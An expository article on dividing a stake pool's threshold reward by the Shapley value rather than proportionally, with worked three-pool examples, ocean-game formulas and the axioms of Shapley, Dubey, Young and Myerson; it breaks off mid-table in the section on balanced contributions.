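# The Shapley value as a rule for sharing a threshold reward among the members of a stake pool

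## What do people share when they pool stake to reach a threshold?

The members of a stake pool share a reward that none of them has enough coins to earn alone. The pool earns the reward only if their combined coins reach a fixed minimum, and the members then need a way to split it. Most pools split it in proportion to the coins each member put in. The Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing what a group earns among its members, often gives a different split.

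### Stake, validators and pools

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator. It needs a way to decide who adds the next batch of transactions, called a block. In Bitcoin, participants called miners compete by spending computing power on a puzzle, a method known as proof of work. Under proof of stake, which Ethereum uses, participants called validators instead lock up some of the system's own coins as their stake. Validators check transactions, create new blocks and watch for malicious activity in return for coins, according to Built In's trade-press introduction *Ethereum Staking*.

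Activating a validator on Ethereum takes at least 32 ether (ETH), the network's coin. *Liquid & pooled staking*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains that people with less can reach the minimum by joining a staking pool. The Ethereum protocol has no built-in pools and pays the validator regardless of who owns the staked coins. Outside services such as Lido and Rocket Pool do the pooling, often through smart contracts (programs on the blockchain that hold and move coins). Some let one person run a validator with a modest deposit and supply the rest from other people's coins. A Rocket Pool operator, for example, puts up 4 ETH per validator. Other blockchains, such as Cardano, build pooling into the protocol.

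Bitcoin miners formed pools earlier and for a different reason, to steady their income. According to Lewenberg, Bachrach and colleagues (2015), in *Bitcoin Mining Pools*, a miner with a state-of-the-art machine could expect to wait 687 days to find a block. Over a few months, most lone miners would earn nothing and a few would earn a great deal. By 2021 the ten largest pools supplied almost 90% of Bitcoin's computing power, according to Can, Hougaard and Pourpouneh (2021), in *On Reward Sharing in Blockchain Mining Pools*. A lone miner who waits long enough still gets paid, whereas a person with 16 ETH who wants to run a validator never earns anything without partners.

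In a mining pool, it is fairly easy to say what a member's machine adds, because twice the computing power finds about twice as many blocks. (Lewenberg and colleagues show that large pools earn slightly more than their share because their members communicate faster.) Mining pools therefore divide rewards by computing power. In a stake pool with a minimum of 32 coins, by contrast, the coin that takes the pool from 31 to 32 adds the whole reward and the next coin adds nothing. But coins are interchangeable, so no particular coin can be identified as the 32nd.

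### The pool as a weighted voting game

Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games*, put this into a simple model. Let $h$ be the threshold, the total stake a pool needs before it earns anything. For a pool $S$ whose members' stakes add up to $m(S)$, the reward is

$$\rho(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(S) \ge h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The 1 stands for the validator's earnings over some period, after the operator deducts running costs, so a payment of 1/4 is a quarter of those earnings. A pool with 32 coins earns the same amount as a pool with 48, and a pool with 31 earns nothing. The formula is a deliberate simplification of Ethereum's design. Kiayias and colleagues mention a reward that grows with stake up to a limit as one alternative for later work.

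Game theorists call this a weighted voting game, in which a group is worth 1 if its members' weights sum to at least the threshold, and 0 otherwise. In a parliament, the weights are the parties' seats and the threshold, which the voting literature calls the quota, is the number of votes a bill needs. In a stake pool, the weights are coins. The usual notation lists the threshold and then the weights, so [32; 16, 8, 8] is a pool of three people who need 32 coins. Weighted voting games belong to a larger family that Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, defined as the games in which every coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent".

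The game assigns a worth to every group the members could form, including the whole pool. In [32; 16, 8, 8], the 16-coin member and one of the 8-coin members would earn nothing as a pair, because their 24 coins fall short of the threshold of 32. A sharing rule can use the worths of the smaller groups or ignore them.

A winning pool is one whose total stake is at least the threshold. Its surplus stake is the total minus the threshold, which is the most coins it could lose and still earn the reward. An essential member, called a veto player in the voting literature, is one without whom the pool falls below the threshold. A member is essential exactly when their stake is larger than the surplus. If a member with stake $a$ leaves, the pool has $m(S) - a$ coins left, and this is less than $h$ exactly when $a$ is greater than $m(S) - h$.

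The model includes only stakes smaller than the threshold. If the threshold is 32 coins, someone with 40 can run one validator alone and needs partners only for the other 8, so only those 8 go into the pool.

The reward-sharing rule specifies a payment to each member of a pool, given the stakes, such that the payments add up to the whole reward. Kiayias and colleagues assume that all pools use the same rule and that members do not renegotiate afterwards. The rule divides a reward the pool already has, which is a separate problem from how a protocol should pay the pools themselves. Brünjes, Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2018) studied the protocol's problem in *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools*, looking for a way to distribute a fixed total among pools so that stakeholders would settle into a chosen number of pools of nearly equal size.

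### Three pools with a threshold of 32

Three small pools illustrate most of what can happen. In each pool, one member has 16 coins and the other members have 8 each.

Pool A is [32; 16, 8, 8]. It has exactly the 32 coins it needs, so all three members are essential, the 8-coin members as much as the 16-coin member.

Pool B is [32; 16, 8, 8, 8], which is Pool A with one more 8-coin member. The total is 40 coins, so the surplus is 8. If any one of the 8-coin members leaves, the remaining 32 coins still earn the reward. If the 16-coin member leaves, the other three have only 24 coins, so the 16-coin member is the only essential one.

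Pool C is [32; 16, 8, 8, 8, 8]. Its total is 48 and its surplus is 16. No member is essential, because the four 8-coin members can reach 32 without the 16-coin member.

Under proportional sharing, each member gets the reward times that member's fraction of the pool's stake, $a/m(S)$. In Pool B, the 16-coin member gets 16/40, or 2/5, of the reward, and each 8-coin member gets 8/40, or 1/5.

| Pool | Stakes | Total | Surplus stake | Essential members | Proportional payments |
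|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 8, 8 | 32 | 0 | all three | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| B | 16, 8, 8, 8 | 40 | 8 | the 16-coin member | 2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| C | 16, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 16 | none | 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |

In all three pools the 16-coin member earns exactly twice what an 8-coin member earns, as one would expect from a rule based only on coins. This ratio stays the same even though the members' positions differ from pool to pool, which is the rule's main weakness as a description of who the pool needs. In Pool A, the only group of members that can reach 32 coins without outside help is the whole pool. Pool B has four such groups, and the 16-coin member belongs to all of them while each 8-coin member belongs to three. Pool C has twelve, of which the 16-coin member belongs to eleven and each 8-coin member to eight.

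In the step from A to B, the fourth member adds 8 coins and receives 1/5 of the reward, although the pool earns no more than before. Half of that 1/5 comes from the 16-coin member, whose share drops from 1/2 to 2/5, and half from the two original 8-coin members, whose shares each drop from 1/4 to 1/5. A real pool might still welcome the newcomer, since the spare coins keep the validator running if one 8-coin member withdraws. The model doesn't include such withdrawals, so the extra stake only dilutes the other members' shares.

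Still, anyone can compute and check a proportional split, and it fits the way the large Ethereum pools pay depositors. Most of them give each depositor tokens that represent the deposit, then pay rewards, after the pool's fee, in one of two ways. Either the holder's number of tokens grows, as with Lido's stETH, or each token becomes redeemable for more ETH, as with Rocket Pool's rETH. The tokens are interchangeable in both designs, so every deposited coin earns the same.

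The Shapley value divides the reward according to how often each member is pivotal across all the orders in which the members could arrive one at a time. The pivotal member in each order is the one whose stake first brings the total to the threshold.

### From voting power to pool rewards

The Shapley value predates blockchains by more than half a century. Shapley derived it for cooperative games in general in "A Value for N-Person Games" (1953), starting from a short list of requirements that a fair division should meet. He later described it as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" (Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*), a description that fits a stake pool well.

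Shapley and Shubik (1954) soon applied the value to voting. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* used it to measure how a legislature's rules divide power among its members, with the United States Congress as an example. They worried that a voting system can contain a bias that its designers neither intended nor noticed. Their measure is now known as the Shapley–Shubik index. In a weighted voting game, the index is the Shapley value, so a pool that adopts the Shapley value pays its members according to their voting power. Shapley and Shubik were measuring influence in a committee and did not propose paying people this way. It takes a further argument to show that a member with half the power should get half the money.

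Research on shareholder voting produced a model that resembles a modern stake pool. In 1978 John Milnor and Shapley studied "oceanic games", in which a few large players face a mass of players, the "ocean", who are each too small to matter alone. In a stake pool, the large players are the members who each hold a sizeable part of the threshold, and the ocean is the many small stakers with a coin or a fraction of a coin each.

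Leonardos, Leonardos and Piliouras (2019) applied this model to blockchains in *Oceanic Games*. Their threshold was half of the network's resources, and the prize was control of the network. They point out that each unit of resources is worth more to a miner who holds 51% than to one who holds 49%, because 51% gives complete control. Value also jumps at the threshold in a pool that needs 32 coins, though the prize is much smaller.

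Others had meanwhile begun treating the pool as a cooperative game. In 2015 Lewenberg and colleagues asked whether Bitcoin pools could divide their earnings so that no group of miners would want to leave, and found that under some network conditions no division achieves this. In 2020 Zhihuai Chen and three co-authors proposed using the Shapley value to pay the members of a mining pool. According to Kiayias and colleagues, Chen's group focused on how to compute the payments and did not study how miners would respond to them.

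In 2025, Kiayias and colleagues compared the Shapley value with proportional sharing for stake pools. In their model, each staker chooses which pool to join knowing how the pools divide the reward, so the sharing rule affects which pools form. They judged the rules by how many separate winning pools can form and last, and by whether a large staker can gain by splitting a stake between several pools under different names. Proportional sharing supported more winning pools. The Shapley value did better against splitting, at least in the arrangements of pools they constructed for it.

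## How does the Shapley value divide the reward?

Suppose the members of a pool put in their coins one at a time, and the pivotal member, whose coins bring the pool up to the threshold, takes the whole reward. A member's Shapley payment is the average of what that member would take over all possible orders.

The random order is only a way to calculate a fixed payment. No pool pays its members by lottery, and the real order of deposits has no effect on what they receive. If a pool instead paid the whole reward to whoever deposited the 32nd coin, everyone would wait to deposit until the pool was just short of 32 coins. Averaging over all the orders removes the advantage of arriving late.

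Since the reward is 1, a member's payment equals the probability that the member is pivotal in a randomly drawn order. Shapley and Shubik used this probability to measure a legislator's power. The payments add up to the whole reward because every order of a winning pool has exactly one pivotal member.

### Pool B, order by order

Pool B, [32; 16, 8, 8, 8], has four members and therefore 24 possible orders. The three 8-coin members are interchangeable, so only the position of the 16-coin member affects when the pool reaches 32. That member takes each of the four positions in six orders.

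| Position of the 16-coin member | Running total of coins | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16, 24, 32, 40 | the third to arrive, who has 8 coins |
| Second | 8, 24, 32, 40 | the third to arrive, who has 8 coins |
| Third | 8, 16, 32, 40 | the 16-coin member |
| Fourth | 8, 16, 24, 40 | the 16-coin member |

The 16-coin member is pivotal in 12 of the 24 orders, so it gets 1/2 of the reward. In the other 12 orders, the 8-coin member that arrives third is pivotal. Each of the three 8-coin members is pivotal in four orders, so each gets 4/24, or 1/6.

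The 16-coin member therefore earns three times as much as an 8-coin member, with twice the coins. Proportional sharing would give them 2/5 and 1/5 of the reward. The difference arises because the 16-coin member is the only one without whom the pool cannot reach the threshold.

### The general formula

For a pool of any size, Kiayias and colleagues give the payment to member $i$ as a weighted sum over the groups who might have arrived before $i$. Call such a group $T$ and let $t$ be the number of people in it, which can be zero. If the pool has $n$ members, the payment is

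$$\phi_i = \sum_{T} w_T\,\bigl[\rho(T \cup \{i\}) - \rho(T)\bigr], \qquad \text{where } w_T = \frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!}.$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to the group $T$. With a threshold reward, it is 1 if $T$'s total stake is below the threshold but reaches it once $i$'s stake is added, and 0 otherwise.

The weight $w_T$ is the probability that the people ahead of $i$ are exactly the members of $T$. The $t$ members of $T$ can arrive in $t!$ orders (for example, $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$), and the people behind $i$ can arrive in $(n-t-1)!$ orders. Multiplying the two gives the number of orders in which exactly $T$ comes before $i$, and dividing by $n!$, the total number of orders, gives $w_T$.

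These weights depend on the size of the group. In a pool of four, the empty group has weight 6/24, each single person 2/24, each pair 2/24 and the full group of three 6/24. A member is equally likely to arrive in any of the four positions, so the weights for each position add up to 1/4. If the member arrives second, any one of the three others could be ahead, so the 1/4 is divided equally among three possible groups. If the member arrives last, only one group can be ahead, and it has the whole 1/4.

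In Pool B, the 16-coin member enables a group to reach the threshold when it joins any of the three pairs of 8-coin members or all three together. Its share is therefore $3 \times 2/24 + 6/24 = 1/2$, as before. An 8-coin member does so only when it joins the 16-coin member and one other 8-coin member. There are two such pairs, so its share is $2 \times 2/24 = 1/6$.

The weights on the groups affect the result. The Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, counts every group equally. In Pool B the 16-coin member closes the gap for four groups and each 8-coin member for two, so the Banzhaf index would divide the reward 2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, which happens to be the proportional split in this pool.

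### One large staker among equal small ones

Listing every order soon becomes impractical as a pool grows, since ten members can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Large pools with many different stakes have to compute or estimate the payments another way. There is a shortcut when every member except one has the same stake.

Let the large staker have stake $a$ and each of the $k$ other members have stake 1, where $a$ and the threshold $h$ are whole numbers and $a$ is less than $h$. One unit of stake can be any number of coins. With a unit of 8 coins, pools A, B and C all have $h = 4$ and $a = 2$, and $k$ is 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

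The large staker is equally likely to arrive after 0, 1, 2 or any other number of small members up to $k$, which makes $k+1$ possibilities. Suppose $j$ small members are already there. The large staker is pivotal if $j$ is below $h$ and $j + a$ is at least $h$, so $j$ must lie between $h-a$ and $h-1$. If $k$ is at least $h$, all $a$ of those values can occur. If $k$ is smaller than $h$, $j$ stops at $k$, which leaves $k-h+a+1$ values. The large staker's payment is therefore

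$$\phi_{\text{large}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k-h+a+1}{k+1} & \text{if } k < h \\[2ex] \dfrac{a}{k+1} & \text{if } k \ge h. \end{cases}$$

The small members split the rest equally. Each gets $\frac{h-a}{k(k+1)}$ in the first case and $\frac{k+1-a}{k(k+1)}$ in the second.

Shapley used the same shortcut in 1967 for a landlord whose field several peasants work. He inserted the landlord at each possible place in the order and averaged the value of the crop that the peasants already present could then grow. When $k$ is below $h$, the large staker plays the same role as the landlord, because the small members can't earn anything by themselves. The reward corresponds to the crop, and it jumps from 0 to 1 once $h-a$ small members have arrived.

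The formula has two cases, depending on whether the large staker is essential. While $k$ is below $h$, the small members can't reach the threshold without the large staker. The numerator is then the surplus stake plus one unit, so the large staker's payment rises with every small member who joins. The payment peaks at $a/h$ when $k = h-1$ and falls with each small member who joins after that.

The formula gives these payments for the three pools:

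| Pool | Stakes | Shapley payments | Proportional payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 8, 8 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| B | 16, 8, 8, 8 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| C | 16, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 2/5, 3/20, 3/20, 3/20, 3/20 | 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |

From A to B, the shares of the two original 8-coin members fall from 1/3 to 1/6 each. Half of what they lose goes to the newcomer and half to the 16-coin member, who adds no coins. This happens because the newcomer makes the small members replaceable, while the pool needs the large one as much as before.

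In the step from B to C, however, the new member's 3/20 comes mostly from the 16-coin member, who loses 1/10 and is no longer essential. The other three lose 1/60 each. So under this rule a large staker has a reason to welcome the fourth member and object to the fifth, while the existing small members lose both times. Under proportional sharing, every existing member loses both times.

### Small stakers as an ocean

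The 8-coin members of these pools are still fairly big, since each holds a quarter of the threshold. Milnor and Shapley's oceanic games (*Values of Large Games II*, 1978) cover the opposite extreme, with infinitely many small players. They call these players an "ocean" to suggest that they have no order or cohesion. Let the ocean in a stake pool have a total stake of $k$ coins.

With infinitely many members, there is no list of orders to average over, so the Shapley value must be calculated another way. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) gives a convenient method in which each member independently draws an arrival time between 0 and 1. Ties have probability zero and all orders are equally likely, so in a finite pool this gives the same result as averaging over orders. When the members are all tiny, chance differences among them cancel out, so almost exactly 30%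 of the ocean's coins have arrived by time 0.3.

A large staker who arrives at a random time therefore finds a random amount $L$ of small stake already in the pool, and $L$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $k$. With one large staker of stake $a$, the pivotal cases are those where $L$ lies between $h-a$ and $h$. If $k$ is at most $h$, the part of this stretch that fits between 0 and $k$ has length $k-(h-a)$. If $k$ is larger than $h$, the whole stretch fits, and its length is $a$. Dividing by $k$ gives the probability:

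$$\phi_{\text{large}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k+a-h}{k} & \text{if } k \le h \\[2ex] \dfrac{a}{k} & \text{if } k > h. \end{cases}$$

The ocean shares the rest at an equal rate per coin, $(h-a)/k^2$ in the first case and $(k-a)/k^2$ in the second. In the first case, the large staker's payment is the pool's surplus stake, $k+a-h$, divided by the ocean's stake.

Dividing the same coins among more people can change a member's payment a lot. The next table keeps the 16-coin member and the threshold of 32, and varies only the number of people who hold the other coins.

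| Total stake | Others hold 8 coins each | Others hold 1 coin each | Others form an ocean | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/3 | 1/17 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 40 | 1/2 | 9/25 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| 48 | 2/5 | 16/33 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the 40-coin pool, dividing the other 24 coins more finely cuts the 16-coin member's payment by a third. The member is pivotal when at least 16 of those 24 coins have already arrived. With three 8-coin members, the amount already there is equally likely to be 0, 8, 16 or 24, so the member is pivotal half the time. With an ocean, the amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 24, so the member is pivotal a third of the time. In the 48-coin pool, finer division raises the member's payment. The proportional payments do not depend on how many people own the other coins.

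The ocean formulas assume that large stakers arrive at uniformly random points in the ocean. Hart's *Values of Mixed Games* shows that games with both an ocean and large players generally have infinitely many possible values, depending on how the large players are placed within the ocean. Uniform arrival is arguably the right choice here because it agrees with finite pools. According to Neyman, in a weighted voting game whose threshold is above zero and below the total stake, the Shapley payments approach the same limit however the ocean is cut into smaller and smaller pieces. For the 40-coin pool in the table, that limit is the 1/3 in the ocean column.

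### Two large stakers

Suppose a pool has two large stakers, with stakes $a_1$ and $a_2$, and an ocean of $k$ coins, where $k$ is at most $h$. Staker 1 arrives when $L_1$ of the ocean's coins are in the pool, and staker 2 arrives when $L_2$ are. Kiayias and colleagues draw each pair $(L_1, L_2)$ as a point in a square with sides of length $k$. All points are equally likely, so staker 1's payment is the fraction of the square's area where staker 1 is pivotal.

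The diagonal of the square separates the two possible orders of the large stakers. With $L_1$ on the horizontal axis, staker 1 arrives before staker 2 at points above the diagonal. At these points, staker 1 is pivotal if $L_1$ is at least $h-a_1$, as in a pool with one large staker. The points above the diagonal where staker 1 is pivotal form a triangle in the top right corner with two sides of length $k+a_1-h$.

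Below the diagonal, staker 2 is already in the pool. The small stakers then need to have brought less, and staker 1 is pivotal if $L_1$ lies between $h-a_1-a_2$ and $h-a_2$. These points form a vertical strip under the diagonal, usually a trapezoid. Adding the two areas and dividing by $k^2$ gives

$$\phi_1 = \frac{\min(k,\,h-a_2)^2 - \max(0,\,h-a_1-a_2)^2 + \max(0,\,k+a_1-h)^2}{2k^2}.$$

For staker 2, swap the subscripts. The maximum and minimum keep the areas inside the square.

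If the threshold is 32, two large stakers hold 16 and 8 coins, and the ocean holds 24, the square's area is $24^2 = 576$. The triangle for the 16-coin staker has two sides of 8 and an area of 32. The strip runs from $L_1 = 8$ to $L_1 = 24$ and has an area of $(24^2-8^2)/2 = 256$. Together they cover 288, half of the square, so the 16-coin staker gets 1/2 of the reward. The same steps give the 8-coin staker 1/6, and the ocean shares the remaining 1/3. Proportional sharing would give the two stakers 1/3 and 1/6 and the ocean 1/2, so the 16-coin staker's gain comes entirely from the ocean.

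Kiayias and colleagues print the formula with $h-a_2$ in place of the minimum, which is correct only if the ocean and staker 2 can reach the threshold without staker 1. In an exactly full pool with two 8-coin stakers and an ocean of 16, the printed version would pay each large staker 5/8 of the reward, so the two together would get more than the whole reward. The error doesn't affect their equilibrium analysis, where the formula applies to a large staker who joins a pool that already wins.

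If the ocean can reach the threshold alone ($k \ge h$) and the two large stakers together have no more than $h$, the areas simplify to

$$\phi_1 = \frac{a_1(k-a_2)}{k^2},$$

and the threshold drops out altogether. Leonardos and colleagues work through a case of this kind, with the threshold at half of a network's resources. One miner has 40% of the resources, another has 9% and the ocean has 51%. The payments are about 65%, 4% and 31%.

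The formula also confirms a result by Milnor and Shapley that Leonardos and colleagues restate. A large newcomer to such a pool earns the same amount per coin as an ocean member did before the newcomer joined. With one large staker already in the pool, that amount is $(k-a_1)/k^2$.

Two large stakers of similar size can also weaken each other. When two miners have 40% each and the ocean has 20%, Leonardos and colleagues calculate that each miner gets 1/4 and the ocean gets 1/2. Each miner needs 10 more percentage points to reach half, which the ocean or the other miner can supply. These proportions are unlikely in a stake pool, because the pool would hold twice the threshold and its members could run two validators instead.

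With a third large staker, the square becomes a cube, and the six possible orders of the large stakers must be handled separately. Kiayias and colleagues say that the exact formula for many large stakers might be too complex to derive. They avoid it by studying arrangements with at most one large staker in each pool, so they consider a second only when a large staker might move into a pool that already has one.

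### What happens when the pool is exactly full

In a pool that holds exactly the threshold stake, such as Pool A, only the last member to arrive can be pivotal. Each of the $n$ members comes last in a fraction $1/n$ of the orders, so each gets $1/n$ of the reward whatever their stake. For example, a member with 31 coins and a partner with one coin would split the reward equally.

Members receive equal shares even when their total stake exceeds the threshold, as long as the surplus is smaller than the smallest member's stake, because every member is then needed to reach the threshold. In a pool with stakes of 20 and 14 and a threshold of 32, each member gets half the reward, although the pool has two spare coins.

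The result for a large staker among many small ones is harsher. If the large staker holds 16 coins in a full pool of 32 and one-coin members hold the rest, the large staker gets 1/17 of the reward for half of the stake. With an ocean of infinitely many small members, the large staker gets nothing, as the formula $(k+a-h)/k$ shows when the surplus is zero, because it would be pivotal only if it arrived after all of them.

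An exactly full pool is also the case that Neyman's convergence result leaves out, and convergence does fail there. Suppose a full pool of 32 coins has 16 members with one coin each and 32 members with half a coin each. The two groups have equal stakes, but the half-coin members get two thirds of the reward because they make up two thirds of the members. Splitting every stake among ten members, or a thousand, would leave that division unchanged, so the payments never converge to the same amount per coin.

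When all the stakers are small, spare coins bring the Shapley value close to proportional sharing. Neyman proved that any group's share of the reward comes close to its share of the stake if the threshold and the surplus are both many times larger than the biggest single stake. A pool whose members each hold a fraction of a coin would therefore pay almost the same under both rules if it held several coins beyond the 32.

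A large staker needs more surplus than that to do well. In the full pool of one 16-coin member and sixteen one-coin members, the large staker receives 1/17 of the reward. Adding a one-coin member raises this to 1/9. The large staker earns at least the proportional share only after ten one-coin members have joined, bringing the total to 42 coins.

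## Which principles of fairness lead to the Shapley value, and which to proportional sharing?

When one member of a pool holds 31 coins and the other holds one, the Shapley value splits the reward equally, while proportional sharing pays them 31/32 and 1/32 of it. Comparing these results does not settle which rule is fairer, so game theorists usually argue from principles. They list conditions, called axioms, that a fair rule should meet, and work out which rules meet all of them. Several such lists are met only by the Shapley value and several others only by proportional sharing, and few of the conditions look unreasonable on their own.

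### Shapley's four axioms

Shapley listed four axioms in 1953. Full payout means that the payments add up to the whole reward. Equal treatment means that two members get the same amount if swapping one for the other never changes whether a group reaches the threshold. The powerless-member axiom means that a member who is not pivotal in any order of arrival gets nothing. Additivity means that when people share the earnings of two ventures, each person's total is the same whether they settle the two accounts separately or together.

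When the reward requires every member of a fixed group, the other principles determine the shares without additivity. Suppose a pool has four members and earns the reward only when three particular members are all present. The fourth member never affects whether the pool earns the reward, so they get nothing. The other three are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and because the whole reward is paid out, each gets 1/3 of it.

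Shapley noticed that every other game is a combination of these fixed-group games, some added and some subtracted. Take Pool B, [32; 16, 8, 8, 8], and call the 16-coin member $L$ and the others $x$, $y$ and $z$. The smallest groups that reach 32 coins are $Lxy$, $Lxz$ and $Lyz$. Write $u_{Lxy}$ for the game in which $L$, $x$ and $y$ must all be present, and so on. Adding the games for the three trios gives each trio a worth of 1, which is correct. It also gives the whole pool a worth of 3, because the whole pool contains all three trios. Subtracting the game that needs all four members twice brings this down to 1:

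$$\text{Pool B} = u_{Lxy} + u_{Lxz} + u_{Lyz} - 2\,u_{Lxyz}.$$

By additivity, the payments combine in the same way. The 16-coin member gets $1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 - 2/4 = 1/2$. An 8-coin member belongs to two of the trios and gets $1/3 + 1/3 - 2/4 = 1/6$. Counting orders of arrival gives the same amounts. The axioms determine every step, so every rule that meets all four pays these amounts.

Proportional sharing meets two of the axioms. It pays out the whole reward, and it is additive because each member takes a fixed fraction of whatever the pool earns. It breaks equal treatment in Pool A, which needs all three members but pays them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. It also pays powerless members. In a pool with stakes of 16, 16 and 8, the two larger members are both needed to reach the threshold of 32 and can reach it without the third, but the third still gets 1/5 of the reward.

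A defender of proportional sharing could reply that a member with 16 coins and a member with 8 are not interchangeable in any ordinary sense. The reply has some force, because equal treatment already assumes a view about which differences between members matter. Einy and Haimanko, in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, explain a version of the axiom as keeping out "irrelevant characteristics of the players", meaning anything apart from their role in the game. The game records only which groups reach the threshold, so the number of coins a member holds is one of those characteristics. For example, a pool of 31 and 1 is the same game as a pool of 16 and 16. Anyone who thinks the coins themselves deserve payment therefore has to reject equal treatment, whether or not they accept additivity.

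### Dubey's replacement for additivity

Additivity can't be used as an axiom for voting games alone, because the sum of two voting games isn't a voting game. A group that wins in both games is worth 2 in the sum, and a voting game allows only 0 and 1. Many rules satisfy the other three axioms, including the Banzhaf index scaled so that its payments add up to 1.

Shapley himself asked whether a list of axioms could work for voting games alone. Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, showed that one could. His replacement for additivity is now known as the transfer axiom. For two voting games $v$ and $w$ with the same members, let a group win in $v \vee w$ if it wins in at least one of them, and in $v \wedge w$ if it wins in both. Each member's payments must then satisfy

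$$\phi(v \vee w) + \phi(v \wedge w) = \phi(v) + \phi(w).$$

A group that wins in both games counts twice on each side of the equation, and a group that wins in only one counts once on each side. The two sides therefore have the same total, so any additive rule satisfies the equation. All four games in it are voting games.

Using the members of Pool B again as an example, let $v$ be the game in which the reward requires $L$, $x$ and $y$, and $w$ the game in which it requires $L$, $x$ and $z$.

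| Who must be present | $L$ | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L$, $x$ and $y$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| $L$, $x$ and $z$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All four | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $L$, $x$, and either $y$ or $z$ | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The bottom row is the sum of the top two rows minus the third. Repeating the step with the remaining trio, $Lyz$, gives Pool B, with payments of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The same procedure works for any pool, because its smallest winning groups determine the whole game.

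Malawski objects that the transfer axiom is mathematically convenient but has no natural interpretation. Einy and Haimanko interpret it as requiring that if two games gain the same winning groups, each member's payment must change by the same amount in both. In the table, moving from the top row to the bottom row makes the trio $Lxz$ a winning group, and so does moving from the third row to the second. In both moves $L$, $x$ and $z$ each gain 1/12 and $y$ loses 1/4. This interpretation makes the axiom easier to understand, but the axiom still looks more like a requirement of consistency than of fairness.

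The axiom also applies to games that cannot arise in a stake pool. Suppose a reward requires either $p$ and $q$ together or $r$ and $s$ together, while the pairs $pr$ and $qs$ earn nothing. No set of stakes can produce this, because the two winning pairs would hold at least 64 coins in total, while the two losing pairs, which contain the same four people, would hold fewer than 64. Someone who cares only about stake pools has no obvious reason to have a view on such a game.

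Full payout is the axiom in Dubey's list that rules out the unscaled Banzhaf index, which meets all the others. A member's unscaled index is the fraction of all groups of other members that the member would bring to the threshold. In Pool B this is 1/2 for the 16-coin member and 1/4 for each of the others, so the index would pay out 5/4 of the reward. Scaling it down to a total of 1 breaks the transfer axiom. Einy and Haimanko question full payout as a condition on measures of voting power, because scaling can distort comparisons between different games. They replace it with a weaker condition, that nobody gains power unless somebody else loses some. Their objection doesn't apply to a pool, which has a fixed sum to divide.

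### Young's route: paying for a member's own contributions

In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a working paper behind a 1985 article, Young (1982) dropped both additivity and the powerless-member axiom. He kept full payout and equal treatment, and added strong monotonicity, which requires that a member's payment not fall if the game changes and the member now adds at least as much as before to every group. A member who adds the same to every group in two games must therefore get the same payment in both, and Young's derivation of the Shapley value needs only this consequence.

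Proportional sharing violates the condition when a partner adds coins the pool doesn't need. Suppose the 16-coin member of Pool A brings 20 coins instead, so that the stakes are 20, 8 and 8. The pool still needs all three members, so each 8-coin member adds as much as before. But their proportional payment drops from 1/4 to 2/9, while their Shapley payment stays at 1/3.

Young's proof that these conditions are enough starts with a game in which no group earns anything. Everyone is interchangeable and the payments add up to zero, so everyone gets zero. A powerless member of any other game likewise adds nothing to any group, so that member must get zero too. Young's conditions therefore imply the powerless-member axiom. The proof then breaks a game into fixed-group games. If a member is missing from at least one of the fixed groups, Young removes the games that member has no part in, which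 simplifies the game without changing the member's contributions. Members who belong to every fixed group are interchangeable, so they split what remains equally. Some of the games used in the proof are not voting games, so the argument is about dividing rewards in general.

Young points out that Shapley's axioms imply his own condition. If a member adds the same amounts in two games, that member is powerless in the difference between the games and is paid nothing there, so additivity makes the two payments equal. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, prove a general form of this, with a proof checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Any rule that is additive, scales with the reward and pays powerless members nothing must pay each member a weighted sum of that member's contributions. Equal treatment then makes the weights depend only on the size of the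 group a member joins, and paying out the full reward fixes them at the values that come from counting the orders in which members can join.

Most people would also defend proportional sharing as paying people for what they contribute. Young measures a contribution by how much it increases the reward, whereas a proportional pool measures it by the number of coins.

### Myerson's balanced contributions

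People join and leave stake pools, and one route to the Shapley value starts from what happens when they leave. In 1980, Myerson, in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, began with the common idea that two people who cooperate should gain equally from it. He showed that this idea leads to a condition called balanced contributions: what you lose if I leave equals what I lose if you leave. For members $i$ and $j$ of a pool $S$,

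$$\phi_i(S) - \phi_i(S \text{ without } j) = \phi_j(S) - \phi_j(S \text{ without } i).$$

In Pool B, if the 16-coin member leaves, only 24 coins remain and an 8-coin member's payment falls from 1/6 to nothing. If an 8-coin member leaves instead, Pool B becomes Pool A and the 16-coin member's payment falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Each loses 1/6 when the other leaves. In Pool C, each would gain 1/10 when the other leaves. Without the 16-coin member, the four others split the reward equally, and each one's payment rises from 3/20 to 1/4. Without one of the 8-coin members, the 16-coin member's payment rises from 2/5 to 1/2.

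| Change in payment | Shapley value | Proportional sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Pool B: an 8-coin member, when the 16-coin member leaves | −1/6 | −1/5 |
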